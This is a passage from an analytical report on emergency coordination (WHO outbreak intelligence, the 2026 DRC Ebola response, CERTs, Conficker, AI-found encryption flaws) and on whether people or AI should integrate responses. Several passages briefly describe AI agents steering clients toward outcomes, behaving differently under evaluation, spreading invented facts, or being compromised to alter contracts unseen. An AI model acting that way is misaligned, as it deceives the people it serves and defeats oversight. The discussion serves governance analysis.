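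By then WHO had known for months that Ebola was spreading. An earlier alert might have helped in the winter of 2013–14, when the virus was circulating unidentified in Guinea. From March onward, the delay came mostly from how institutions responded to the information they had.

### What machines screen and what people verify

AI is already established at the start of this process. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led system dating from 2017, searches public information for signs of outbreaks. More than 110 countries and about 30 organizations and networks were using it when WHO (2025) announced version 2.0, which launched on 13 October 2025.

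EIOS collects hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of online sources. Software sorts each item by topic, using lists of terms in many languages, and extracts details such as places and organizations. Analysts then search and filter the results and flag whatever deserves a closer look. The volume is a problem for them. It rose tenfold in the early days of COVID-19, according to WHO's *Collaboration*, an account of the technical projects around the system.

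The new version adds AI that looks for signals and automatic transcription and translation of radio broadcasts. Radio matters because internet access is poor in some of the places where epidemics start, and a local station may mention a strange illness that is never reported online. WHO and its partners have also been working on summaries of related articles, alerts for unusual patterns, and a filter that learns to spot irrelevant items from analysts' past choices.

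People still decide whether a signal describes something real. In Ghana, more than 50 users from the health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies monitor and verify signals together (EIOS, 2025). Verification can require calling a district clinic or testing a blood sample in a laboratory.

The 2026 outbreak shows how much verification matters. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the organization's intelligence staff identified 76 possible Ebola events in 23 countries and territories between 18 May and 28 August. Investigation and laboratory tests confirmed six of them, about one in 13, and ruled out the other 70. By comparison, Microsoft's software isolates a computer only when it is expected to be right 99 times in 100.

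Both thresholds make sense for their purpose. It is reasonable to collect many weak signals, because missing a case of Ebola can be disastrous, while checking a false report takes a few days' work. But a system that automatically sent a team after each signal would have been wrong 12 times out of 13. That rate also reflects an unusual period, when doctors everywhere were watching for Ebola and a feverish traveler could easily raise suspicion.

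Evidence that EIOS speeds up reporting is encouraging but limited. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, compared countries' reporting before and after staff trained on the system. Reporting times fell from 14 to 11 days among frequent users, from 27 to 19 among moderate users, and from 13 to 7 among occasional users. Frequent users improved the least, though they should have improved the most if the software were responsible for most of the gain. Training, extra attention to surveillance or recovery from the pandemic could explain part of the change. In countries that used EIOS, the share of events first reported by national authorities also rose from 68% to 85%, while it fell in countries with little or no use.

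WHO is also beginning to apply AI to later decisions. Its Berlin hub is building what WHO describes as a prototype simulator, which compares outbreak scenarios to help officials choose control measures. Such a tool could inform a ministry's priorities, but the ministry would still have to set them.

### Delays that faster detection cannot shorten

The DRC's outbreak had passed 12,000 cases by 26 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Ebola cases in Congo surpass 12,000 in fastest-growing outbreak* (2026). These numbers don't measure GOARN's own performance, because the response also involves the government, several UN agencies and many charities. But they help to distinguish the delays that better information could shorten from those it could not.

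Some of the early delay came from a lack of information. The first suspected patient fell ill on 25 April, and laboratory confirmation came on 14 May. WHO calls this a four-week gap, though its own dates are 19 days apart. Doctors had little reason to suspect Ebola while other infections with similar symptoms were circulating, and GeneXpert, a widely used testing platform, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. AI might have found a pattern in the deaths sooner, but only if somebody had recorded them, and confirming the cause would still have required a test that could detect the virus.

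By August the laboratories had largely caught up with demand. Their number had grown from two to 22, and they could process more than 3,000 samples a day but were receiving only 400 to 500, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Reaching people was harder. During one week that month, response teams received between 1,067 and 1,904 alerts a day and investigated 75% to 92% of them. In Ituri, the worst-affected province, they investigated 67%. On 26 August teams saw 22,091 of the 26,850 people they were supposed to be monitoring after contact with a patient and missed the other 4,759.

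More alerts would have added to this backlog. A program that ranked alerts by urgency might have helped the teams use their time better, but somebody still had to travel to each household, often through areas where armed groups were fighting. In late August one of those groups, AFC/M23, announced restrictions on travel to and from affected areas under government control. Visiting experts could not change those restrictions, and WHO advised the government to negotiate safe corridors for responders.

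Staff and money also ran short. In September, WHO warned that the country did not have enough health workers for its treatment centers, according to ABC News' *Congo is running short of health workers* (2026). The joint plan for June to November sought US$518 million (WHO, 2026), but the UN and its partners acknowledged in Africa CDC's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that late payment of frontline workers was causing tension and slowing the response. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also complained of persistent gaps between resources and action in MSF's *Ebola in DRC*.

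The consequences were still visible in November, six months after everyone involved knew that the country had Ebola. Of 512 deaths reported over about two weeks, 335 occurred outside treatment centers, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Many of these patients never reached a treatment bed.

In a July 2022 survey of 47 GOARN partner institutions in Asia and the Pacific, only 19 said they could send someone immediately. Others described long approval procedures, a lack of trained people and urgent work at home. These obstacles arise after a request arrives, so making requests faster would not remove them.

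Remote work can relieve part of this shortage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, closed borders and quarantine rules made travel slow or impossible, so GOARN arranged for some experts to advise from their home countries. Two-thirds of the institutions in the 2022 survey were interested in doing more remote work. The British data modeler in 2026 also worked remotely, and an AI service could plausibly take over such modeling. Analysis is easy to provide from a distance, but the response in Ituri had a greater shortage of people who could sit with a frightened family and persuade them to let a patient go to a treatment center.

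## How computer emergency response teams coordinate without command

GOARN can leave the hard decisions to the government that invited it. Computer emergencies often have no government in that position, because an attack can reach machines in dozens of countries within hours, and most of those machines belong to companies or private individuals. CERTs, also called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), coordinate the people who make, own and repair the machines, but most of these people are free to ignore the teams.

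### From the Morris worm to a forum of teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded much of the network, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the technical work at Berkeley and MIT, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) reports that most sites were clear of the worm within two days.

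This was fast but wasteful. Groups that did not know of each other repeated the same work and issued conflicting fixes, according to the official history of FIRST, an international forum of response teams. Many users did not know whom to tell. There were enough experts, since an informal network of users and administrators managed and resolved the incident, as the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) notes. But these experts had no agreed place to send what they knew.

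At a review meeting on 8 November, officials and researchers made a central coordination center their first recommendation. According to the list that Lawrence Castro of the National Computer Security Center sent out afterward, site managers "need a place to report problems and to obtain solutions." DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 13 December, less than six weeks after the worm, and based its coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

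DARPA (1988) explained that the internet contained too many kinds of computers and networks for any one organization to have all the necessary expertise. The center would therefore keep a list of contacts, including technical experts, site managers, manufacturers and investigators, and connect them when something went wrong. Other communities could copy the model, and the Department of Energy soon set up its own team.

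As teams multiplied, they had trouble coordinating with each other. They had different funders and reporting rules, and worked in different languages and time zones. In October 1989 another worm, Wank, exposed how poorly they communicated, and in 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It gives its members common standards and a way to find one another, but it does not direct their work.

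### What a national team can order

A response team's powers depend on its constituency, the set of people and machines it serves. A company's own team can usually disconnect a company computer, because the company owns it and employs the person using it. A national team serves a whole country but owns almost none of the computers in it. The CERT Coordination Center's handbook for new teams distinguishes among teams that have full authority over their constituents, teams that share decisions with them, and teams that can only advise them. Most national teams can only advise, at least outside government.

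The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has somewhat more power. It can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to the military or intelligence agencies. In early 2024, it gave civilian agencies about 48 hours to disconnect certain remote-access products made by Ivanti. A private hospital using the same products received this information only as advice. CISA can also subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure, but the owner does not have to act on CISA's warning.

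A national team could not have ordered anyone to reconnect the blood laboratory's workstation or keep it isolated. It might have known whether the same malicious code had appeared at other hospitals and what the intruders did there next. That would have helped the hospital judge how dangerous it was to reconnect the workstation.

In the European Union, the 2022 NIS2 directive requires every member state to designate at least one CSIRT. Organizations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The team should reply to the early warning within a day where possible. The directive gives supervisory authorities the power to issue binding instructions. These authorities may belong to the same agency as the response team, but they have a different job. An organization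 might be slower to ask for help from a team that could also fine it.

The national teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions meet in the CSIRTs network. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat. Members exchange information about incidents, and a country under attack can ask the others to discuss a joint response and, where possible, carry it out. A separate network of crisis officials, EU-CyCLONe, handles large incidents that need decisions from ministers. The technical teams therefore supply much of the shared information about an incident, while people with a political mandate set priorities that affect whole countries.

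### How reports become a warning

Suppose the hospital's security staff report the break-in to the national team. They send a digital fingerprint of the malicious file and a list of the internet addresses it contacted. The team gives the report a case number, checks that it is genuine and judges how urgent it is. Then it looks for matches with other reports, which no hospital could find on its own. Two other hospitals may have reported the same file that week, each believing it was the only victim.

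The team then has to warn other hospitals without exposing the ones that reported. It uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that British officials devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know |
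| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and only the sender can relax it. The hospital might mark its report Amber+Strict because the report describes its network layout. The national team would ask the hospital's permission to remove its name and send the fingerprint to other hospitals under Green. A public advisory marked Clear could then tell everyone what to look for and what to repair. As recipients reply with corrections or new cases, the team updates the warning.

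Teams follow the labels, which are not legally binding by themselves, because a team that leaks a confidential report will probably receive fewer reports afterward. This makes coordination slower than the technology requires. Software can compare two fingerprints instantly and already passes them between organizations in standard formats, but the hospital's lawyer may take a day to approve sharing the fingerprint. An AI service could match the reports and draft the advisory, but it would still have to wait for that approval.

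### How a finder and vendors agree on a date

Response teams also handle flaws that nobody is known to have exploited yet. In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately so that the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) can fix it before the public learns the details. Often the finder and the vendor manage this by themselves. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center helps when the vendor does not answer or when many vendors' products have the same flaw.

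The coordinator checks the report, works out whose products the flaw affects and contacts those vendors in confidence. The vendors confirm the problem, develop fixes and agree on a date to release them together. If one vendor publishes early, attackers can study its fix and learn how to exploit the other vendors' products. A very slow vendor delays fixes for everyone else's customers as well as its own.

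The coordinator cannot order a slow vendor to fix a flaw faster, but it can make the flaw public. By default, the CERT Coordination Center does so 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It can shorten or extend this period, for example when attackers are already using the flaw or when a repair requires changing a widely used standard. A known deadline gives vendors a reason to cooperate.

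In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Many competing products had the flaw, so he needed their vendors to coordinate. Sixteen experts met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan the response, and the vendors released their fixes together on 8 July, with an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center. Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for about a month, so that operators could install the fixes, but the details came out after 13 days. The vendors and experts who joined the plan had kept the secret for more than three months, but the coordinators had little influence over researchers outside it.

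### One name for each flaw

Everyone involved in a disclosure has to know that they are talking about the same flaw, so the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has issued identifiers for flaws since 1999. The flaw Kaminsky found, for instance, is CVE-2008-1447. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the program with US government funding, and several hundred authorized organizations, including software companies and national teams, assign the numbers. A hospital technician can use the number in a warning to find the right repair and check whether the hospital's vulnerability scanner looks for that flaw.

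In April 2025 the program nearly lost its funding. MITRE warned the CVE board in a letter, which became public on 15 April, that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE expected that an interruption would affect vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

Since the service never stopped, nobody learned how much damage an interruption would have done. MITRE said that existing records would remain available online, so the trouble would have started with new flaws and grown over the following weeks. The program had published about 40,000 records in 2024, before the surge in reported flaws in 2026. The alarm was still reasonable, because security teams in many countries, most of which paid nothing toward the program, had built their procedures on a service that depended on a single government contract.

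Some of them began preparing alternatives. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to give the program broader support, and Luxembourg's response team proposed a more decentralized numbering system. ENISA opened a European vulnerability database in May, though NIS2 had already required one. These projects reduce dependence on a single funder. But if they issue numbers without agreeing on them, one flaw could again have several names, the problem CVE was created to solve.

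### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released four weeks earlier. At its peak it had infected an estimated 5 million to 15 million machines. Each day the infected machines tried to reach domains from a list of 250, where the worm's unknown author could leave new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so defenders could register or block the domains first.

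No government or national team led this effort. The most detailed account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the Department of Homeland Security commissioned. The organizers, most of whom already knew each other, started a mailing list on 28 January 2009. They agreed on a plan a week later in Atlanta, at an already scheduled conference on domain name system security.

Microsoft joined, as did antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure and researchers from Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation. The companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz could block domains in bulk, as could China's registry, which the group had expected to be hard to persuade. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its registration fees, which it said it had never been asked to do before. The fees mattered because the security company FireEye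 had recently tried the same method against another network of infected computers and had run out of money after about two weeks.

By 12 February the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days. Conficker's author then released a version that, starting on 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries to help, and ICANN had never tried to organize all of them in an emergency. Some replied that they needed a court order to block a name somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most eventually cooperated, and by 1 April the group had blocked all the domains.

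A week later the author updated many of the infected machines anyway, through direct connections between them that did not need the domains. The update installed a program that tried to scare people into buying fake antivirus software. That was a nuisance compared with the attack on critical infrastructure that some experts had feared.

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, and all but one considered the effort at least a qualified success in preventing a major attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the members were judging their own work and nobody knows whether the worm's author ever intended such an attack. There is much better evidence that competing companies and dozens of national registries could act together within weeks, because they blocked the domains. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* drew the same lesson and called trust critical.

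Members judged the cleanup of infected computers much more harshly. One called it an "absolute failure," and at least five million machines still had the worm a year after its release. The group could block a domain by persuading one registry, but to clean the machines it had to reach millions of owners, many of whom had pirated copies of Windows that they did not update. Internet providers could have contacted some of these owners, but the group communicated with providers haphazardly.

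It also made serious mistakes. In March it failed to register two or three domains in time (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and more machines updated themselves to the new version. Conficker had generated at least 4,250 domains in the first 17 days of that month, so even three misses would be a success rate above 99.9%, but Conficker's author needed only one domain to be missed. Most of those checking the lists were volunteers with full-time jobs, and several thought that a paid staff of two or three might have caught some of the errors.

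Nobody could order a particular person to do the checking. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one member recalled, because people would have quit. The mailing list, which had at least 300 subscribers by late March, was becoming unwieldy for major decisions. In mid-March the group split into subgroups, which did not always tell each other what they were doing. An incident commander would see this as a span-of-control problem and appoint supervisors. But many members thought that informality and consensus had kept rival companies in the group. They recommended both a formal leadership team and a consensus model "without hierarchy," but did not really explain how to have both.

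National authorities contributed little as institutions. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge," although the government had funded some of the research that the group used to analyze the worm. Officials received information mostly through personal contacts and shared little in return.

### AI findings about encryption in 2026

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can repair the flaw. In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption, which no vendor can fix. The remedy is to switch to another encryption method, but someone first has to judge whether that is necessary.

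The first findings concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases two of its standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on *structured* lattices. Their extra regularity makes them efficient but may also give an attacker more to exploit.

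On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of results from its unreleased Claude models to independent cryptographers and the US government. Rumors spread before anyone had published anything. Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that 21 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group had not explained how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group, worked at Anthropic but said it was independent of the company.

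Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG released its assessment the same day, 14 days after receiving the drafts. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result implies that the security of structured lattices would grow more slowly than experts had believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way. At the sizes now in use, the new method needs vastly more computation than older methods, which are already far out of reach. Even a 302-digit number of quantum operations would not be nearly enough. The reviewers did, however, expect the method to improve. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices.

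Reaching this verdict required people who could assess the mathematics of lattices, understand quantum algorithms, and use a statement about how the attack scales to estimate the resources needed against two particular standards. CIRG lists members from industry and from universities in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Anthropic had sent the drafts to only some of them. The reviewers also used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would need, but people remained responsible for deciding what the estimate meant for everyone else.

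They advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. They also recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and designs that make it easy to swap one scheme for another. They added that AI laboratories should report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Normal disclosure does not cover such reports, because a vendor has nothing to fix when an attack fails, but a serious failed attempt is useful evidence that a system is sound.

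On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The announcement came 17 days after the drafts went out and three days after publication. A private group could offer its opinion sooner, but organizations that must follow federal standards needed to hear from NIST.

By then a second set of findings had caused confusion. On 2 December three US government bodies, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to the lattice papers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) clarified that these were separate weaknesses, which the two companies had found independently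 and reported to the government, and that they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot measure how long this assessment took.

The secrecy left other experts guessing. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University tried to infer the problem from the encryption methods that the NSA still considered acceptable. Soghoian argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's statement did not help much, because it named no affected algorithms and seemed to address only the published work. He warned that frightened organizations might rush their upgrades and take down important systems.

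There is good reason to withhold the method while people still depend on the weak systems, but leaving owners unsure which systems are weak is harder to justify. The NSA's guidance told operators of national security systems what to remove, but hospitals and banks had to work out for themselves how far the same list applied to them.

Replacing the encryption will take much longer than assessing it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Federal agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else.

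## The view that people should remain the integrating layer

ICS, GOARN and the computer emergency teams give their coordinators very different powers, but in all three the coordinators are people. Some writers and officials think people should keep this role even when AI services do most of the specialist work. They want people to choose among plans, settle conflicts between agencies, and keep the power to stop what the AI services are doing.

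### Four versions of the proposal

Drexler separates decisions in which speed is critical from those in which quality matters more. In tactical tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a faster machine can have a decisive advantage, and he expects competition to push people to hand these tasks to machines. A strategy guides action over a longer period, so people usually have time to think about it. They can then use a machine's judgment without giving up the decision, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. At five o'clock, the hospital's managers might receive three plans, each with its drawbacks for patients and for the network, and choose one within minutes.

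Drexler wants such a system to show costs, benefits and risks separately, since people may disagree about how to weigh them. If developers reward the system whenever events turn out well, it can get more reward by steering its client toward a particular choice. They can avoid this by rewarding it for how well each option would work if the client chose it.

Drexler's *Framework* essay describes an open agency in which separate systems propose and criticize plans, people choose among them, and specialized services carry out the chosen plan with fixed budgets and limited authority. He compares this to a space program, which can reach the Moon although nobody in it understands everything. The arrangement suits projects that combine many skills over time, such as building a factory, but Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better at a fast, narrow task like driving. Fighting a wildfire has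 features of both, because it lasts for days but requires some decisions within minutes.

In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, American emergency managers Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello recommend treating emergency managers and AI agents as a *joint cognitive system*, a single system whose human and machine parts think together. Kates plans for disruptions at a chain of more than 1,000 convenience stores, and Martuscello directs emergency management in Nashua, New Hampshire. The idea of a joint cognitive system comes from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who argued in 1983 that designers should consider people and machines as an integrated whole.

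Kates and Martuscello illustrate the alternative with a hypothetical flood. A forecasting system predicts which streets will flood and alerts residents' phones, and a navigation app directs them around the water. Officials are still convening when they learn people are already leaving. They then have to check the routes and match their own messages to advice the public is following. The forecast may well be right, but officials and residents no longer share an understanding of what is happening.

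Proponents of this view want managers to check predictions against reports from the ground, refine the evacuation plan and coordinate the warnings. Besides approving the machine's plan, managers need to understand how the system can fail and be able to do its work by hand, since many of the best tools depend on a network connection that a flood might cut.

Six national cyber agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, have turned a similar preference into joint guidance, which CISA (2026), one of the six, announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) mainly concerns agents built on large language models, and advises organizations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent,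 should decide which actions need approval. Agreement among several agents may be enough when the stakes are moderate, but the agencies want human approval as well when the stakes are high.

They also tell organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. Under these rules, someone at the hospital would have to classify the act of isolating each machine before any attack happened. Disconnecting a workstation that matches blood would have a high impact, even though it is easy to reverse and so looks safe to automate.

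The most prominent statement of the view came from Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use. Two months earlier, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, 2026).

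Burnham was mostly worried about AI systems that build their successors without human direction, and did not discuss who should coordinate ambulances. But his argument that elected governments should shape AI's future applies to emergencies too. His fairly modest definition of control requires that AI do what people want, and that people be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. A supervisor who watches a machine orchestrator and can halt it might meet that standard without making any individual decisions.

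### Authority and the concentration of power

These proposals draw on five arguments. Two are about legitimacy: only people hold legal and political authority over the agencies, and no single machine should gain power over the whole response. The other three are about ability: people know things that no system records, separate human coordinators do not all fail in the same way, and the delay from human coordination gives time to notice errors. Better AI can weaken the arguments about ability, but even an orchestrator that never made mistakes would need someone's permission to redirect another agency's ambulances.

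The argument based on authority fits how human responders are organized. An incident commander's power comes from a senior official, and GOARN's experts leave decisions to the host government. Drexler similarly argues that law and institutional rules often require human oversight of medical research, so providing it is part of the task.

But people don't have this authority simply because they are human. The organizers of the Conficker Working Group could not order a single registry to block a domain. Officials can also delegate it. A health authority might let an orchestrator move its ambulances during a declared emergency, much as a mayor lets an incident commander direct the city's crews. The authority would still come from officials who could withdraw it and would have to answer for the result. The argument therefore strongly supports having people perform the last two integrating functions,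 settling conflicts between agencies and authorizing or stopping action, but gives little reason to have them keep the common picture, which requires no power over anyone.

Accountability strengthens the case for keeping people as the integrating layer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a chain of agents that plan, retrieve information and act, each within a narrow scope. When such a chain approves a wrong payment, investigators may struggle to find which component caused the error or to assign responsibility. Assigning responsibility is easier when there is a named commander, provided the commander had real power to change the outcome.

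Concentrated power is dangerous partly because it is a security risk. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all that access and can alter contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal. If an agent coordinating a region's emergency response were compromised in the same way, the attacker would control the region's ambulances.

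Good engineering can reduce that risk, but a political problem would remain. Even if the orchestrator fighting a fire performs well, officials who learn about the fire only from the orchestrator cannot easily overrule it, because they have no independent basis for disagreeing.

Drexler's remedy is to separate the roles, but several AI systems with different owners and limited budgets could also keep any one machine from controlling everything. The argument is a stronger case for dividing power than for giving the divided power to people. Human involvement matters most at the level above, where someone must be able to change the division or remove a system.

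It is also unclear how well the division would work. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's essay on separating these roles, found it insufficiently grounded and asked for a comparison with single agents, using control theory, mechanism design and political science. The request is fair, because Drexler relies heavily on the record of human institutions, which includes the Moon landings but also the separate military chains of command during Hurricane Katrina.

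### Local knowledge, shared mistakes and delay

Kates and Martuscello expect people to contribute "ground truth" and knowledge of what a particular community needs. The unrecorded deaths early in the Ituri Ebola outbreak support this view. In the hospital case, a technician knows that the isolated workstation is used to match blood, and none of the four AI services has that information.

But a human commander would learn about the workstation only if the technician's report got through, and an orchestrator could ring the laboratory and ask. Local knowledge is a good reason to keep people close to the work and give them a direct way to reach the coordinator, but it is a weaker reason for the coordinator to be human. It seems plausible that an experienced manager might know whom to call, or might hear things that staff would hesitate to tell a machine, but Kates and Martuscello give no evidence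 of how much this improves a response. Better records and sensors would gradually reduce the advantage.

A numerical example illustrates the argument that separate human coordinators fail differently. Suppose three coordinators review a plan, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious hazard. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 plans. If half of each coordinator's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same wrong map, all three miss it about once in 20 plans. That is 50 times as often, although each coordinator's own miss rate is still 10%.

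Copies of one AI model are likely to share causes of error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that one agent may invent a fact that the next accepts as true, spreading the mistake through the system. People from different professions probably have more varied blind spots. But they also share causes of error, such as the fear of losing trade that discouraged governments from reporting Ebola openly in 2014. Officials who all consult the same AI adviser would share another cause of error.

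AI systems can also provide variety without people. The agencies recommend independent monitoring systems and agents that check each other's outputs, and Drexler wants diverse critics. The argument also doesn't support putting one person in charge, because a lone incident commander is a single point of failure. ICS gets its variety from a safety officer whose job differs from the commander's. This argument has the least evidence of the five. It needs a study comparing the errors of human coordinators with those of a deliberately varied set of AI systems.

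Waiting helps only when somebody can use the time to find a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error in time, *H* the harm the wrong action would do, and *D* the harm expected from waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *H* exceeds *D*.

Even with a perfect reviewer (*c* = 1), review is not always worth the delay. Microsoft's isolation software has a 1% error rate, so review is worthwhile only if a wrong isolation would do more than 100 times as much harm as the wait. That may be true for a blood laboratory but is unlikely for an ordinary office computer. About 92% of WHO's Ebola signals in 2026 were false, so verification was worthwhile if responding to a false alarm would have done more than about 1.1 times as much harm as waiting.

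This also explains why the agencies link human approval to how much impact an action has and how hard it is to reverse. If people can undo an action quickly, a mistake usually does less harm and there is less reason to wait. As AI services become more accurate, *p* falls and the case for delay weakens, though it could remain strong for an action that might kill hundreds of people. The chance of catching an error may also fall. The agencies acknowledge that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them and produce long, repetitive logs that make useful signals hard to find.

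### Abuse of power and slow decisions

Human coordinators can abuse their position, and AI services may make abuse easier. A commander who sends engines to protect a friend's property depends on crews who may refuse, or tell a reporter afterward. Services that carry out every valid instruction remove much of that check, so one official directing thousands of them could have more personal power than any incident commander today. Drexler himself argues that AI can be more stable and transparent than people "with their personal agendas and ambitions."

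The supporters' best answer is to divide human power as well. ICS already does some of this through the senior official's delegation and the safety officer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to alter the logs, and a coordinator's orders could be protected in the same way. Burnham proposes that independent experts check the companies that develop AI, but his proposals don't provide anyone to check the officials who use it, which an emergency also requires.

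Slow decisions can lead to deaths even when there is no abuse. Some delays, like WHO's before it declared an Ebola emergency in 2014, bring no benefit because nobody uses the time to check a doubtful fact. Pressure to act quickly is also growing in computer security. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

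Drexler replies that people can choose a strategy slowly and still have it carried out quickly. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. He expects that events will rarely require a superhumanly fast change of strategy. Even then, he adds, a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and make a "quick, gut choice."

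The nuclear example shows that a fast response does not require a machine to choose the strategy, but the gut choice is less convincing. Someone who picks a plan in five seconds supplies authority but very little judgment, and the system that wrote the menu has already largely determined the decision. Emergencies also produce surprises more often than factory projects do, and many of the choices they force are tactical by Drexler's own definition. He would presumably let software isolate the computer or reroute an ambulance around a closed road. His argument better suits decisions such as whether to empty the hospital, where the agencies have several hours to act and must agree.

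### What would count against the view

Drexler considers it risky to cede high-level decisions without high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose what people want, and he expects the benefits of ceding them to become slight. A long record of sound choices by AI would undermine the claim about risk, and evidence that people's choices of strategy regularly caused large losses would undermine the claim about benefits. He also predicts that senior leaders will keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them, but that could be true even if the leaders made worse decisions than a machine would.

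The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In the meantime, organizations can give agents more independence in stages and withdraw it after failures. The agencies do not specify what evaluation results would be good enough, but they warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good results alone should not satisfy them.

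Kates and Martuscello propose no test of their claim, but several cities could test it by running the same flood exercise with an orchestrator alone and with managers working alongside it. If the orchestrator alone kept officials and residents equally well informed, met unusual local needs and moved people to safety at least as quickly, the joint system would lose its main practical advantage.

Burnham's "always" allows no exception for such a result. The AI Security Institute, the government body that advises him, wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If they did, it would show that human control is hard to keep, which Burnham already treats as a reason for international guardrails. An argument based on elected government would stop applying only if voters and their representatives chose to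 hand over the decision, and they would need a way to take it back.

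## The view that machines will take over integration

Emergency agencies might hand the integrating role to machines one task at a time, because each handover saves a few minutes or part of a salary. People could then lose the role without anyone having decided to take it from them. This prediction is separate from the claim that a machine would do the job better. An agency might adopt an orchestrator that makes worse plans than its staff because it is faster or cheaper, or reject one that makes better plans. Tests are needed to show whether machines do the job better, but predicting whether they will take it over requires knowing what pushes agencies to automate.

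### Disaster Copilot

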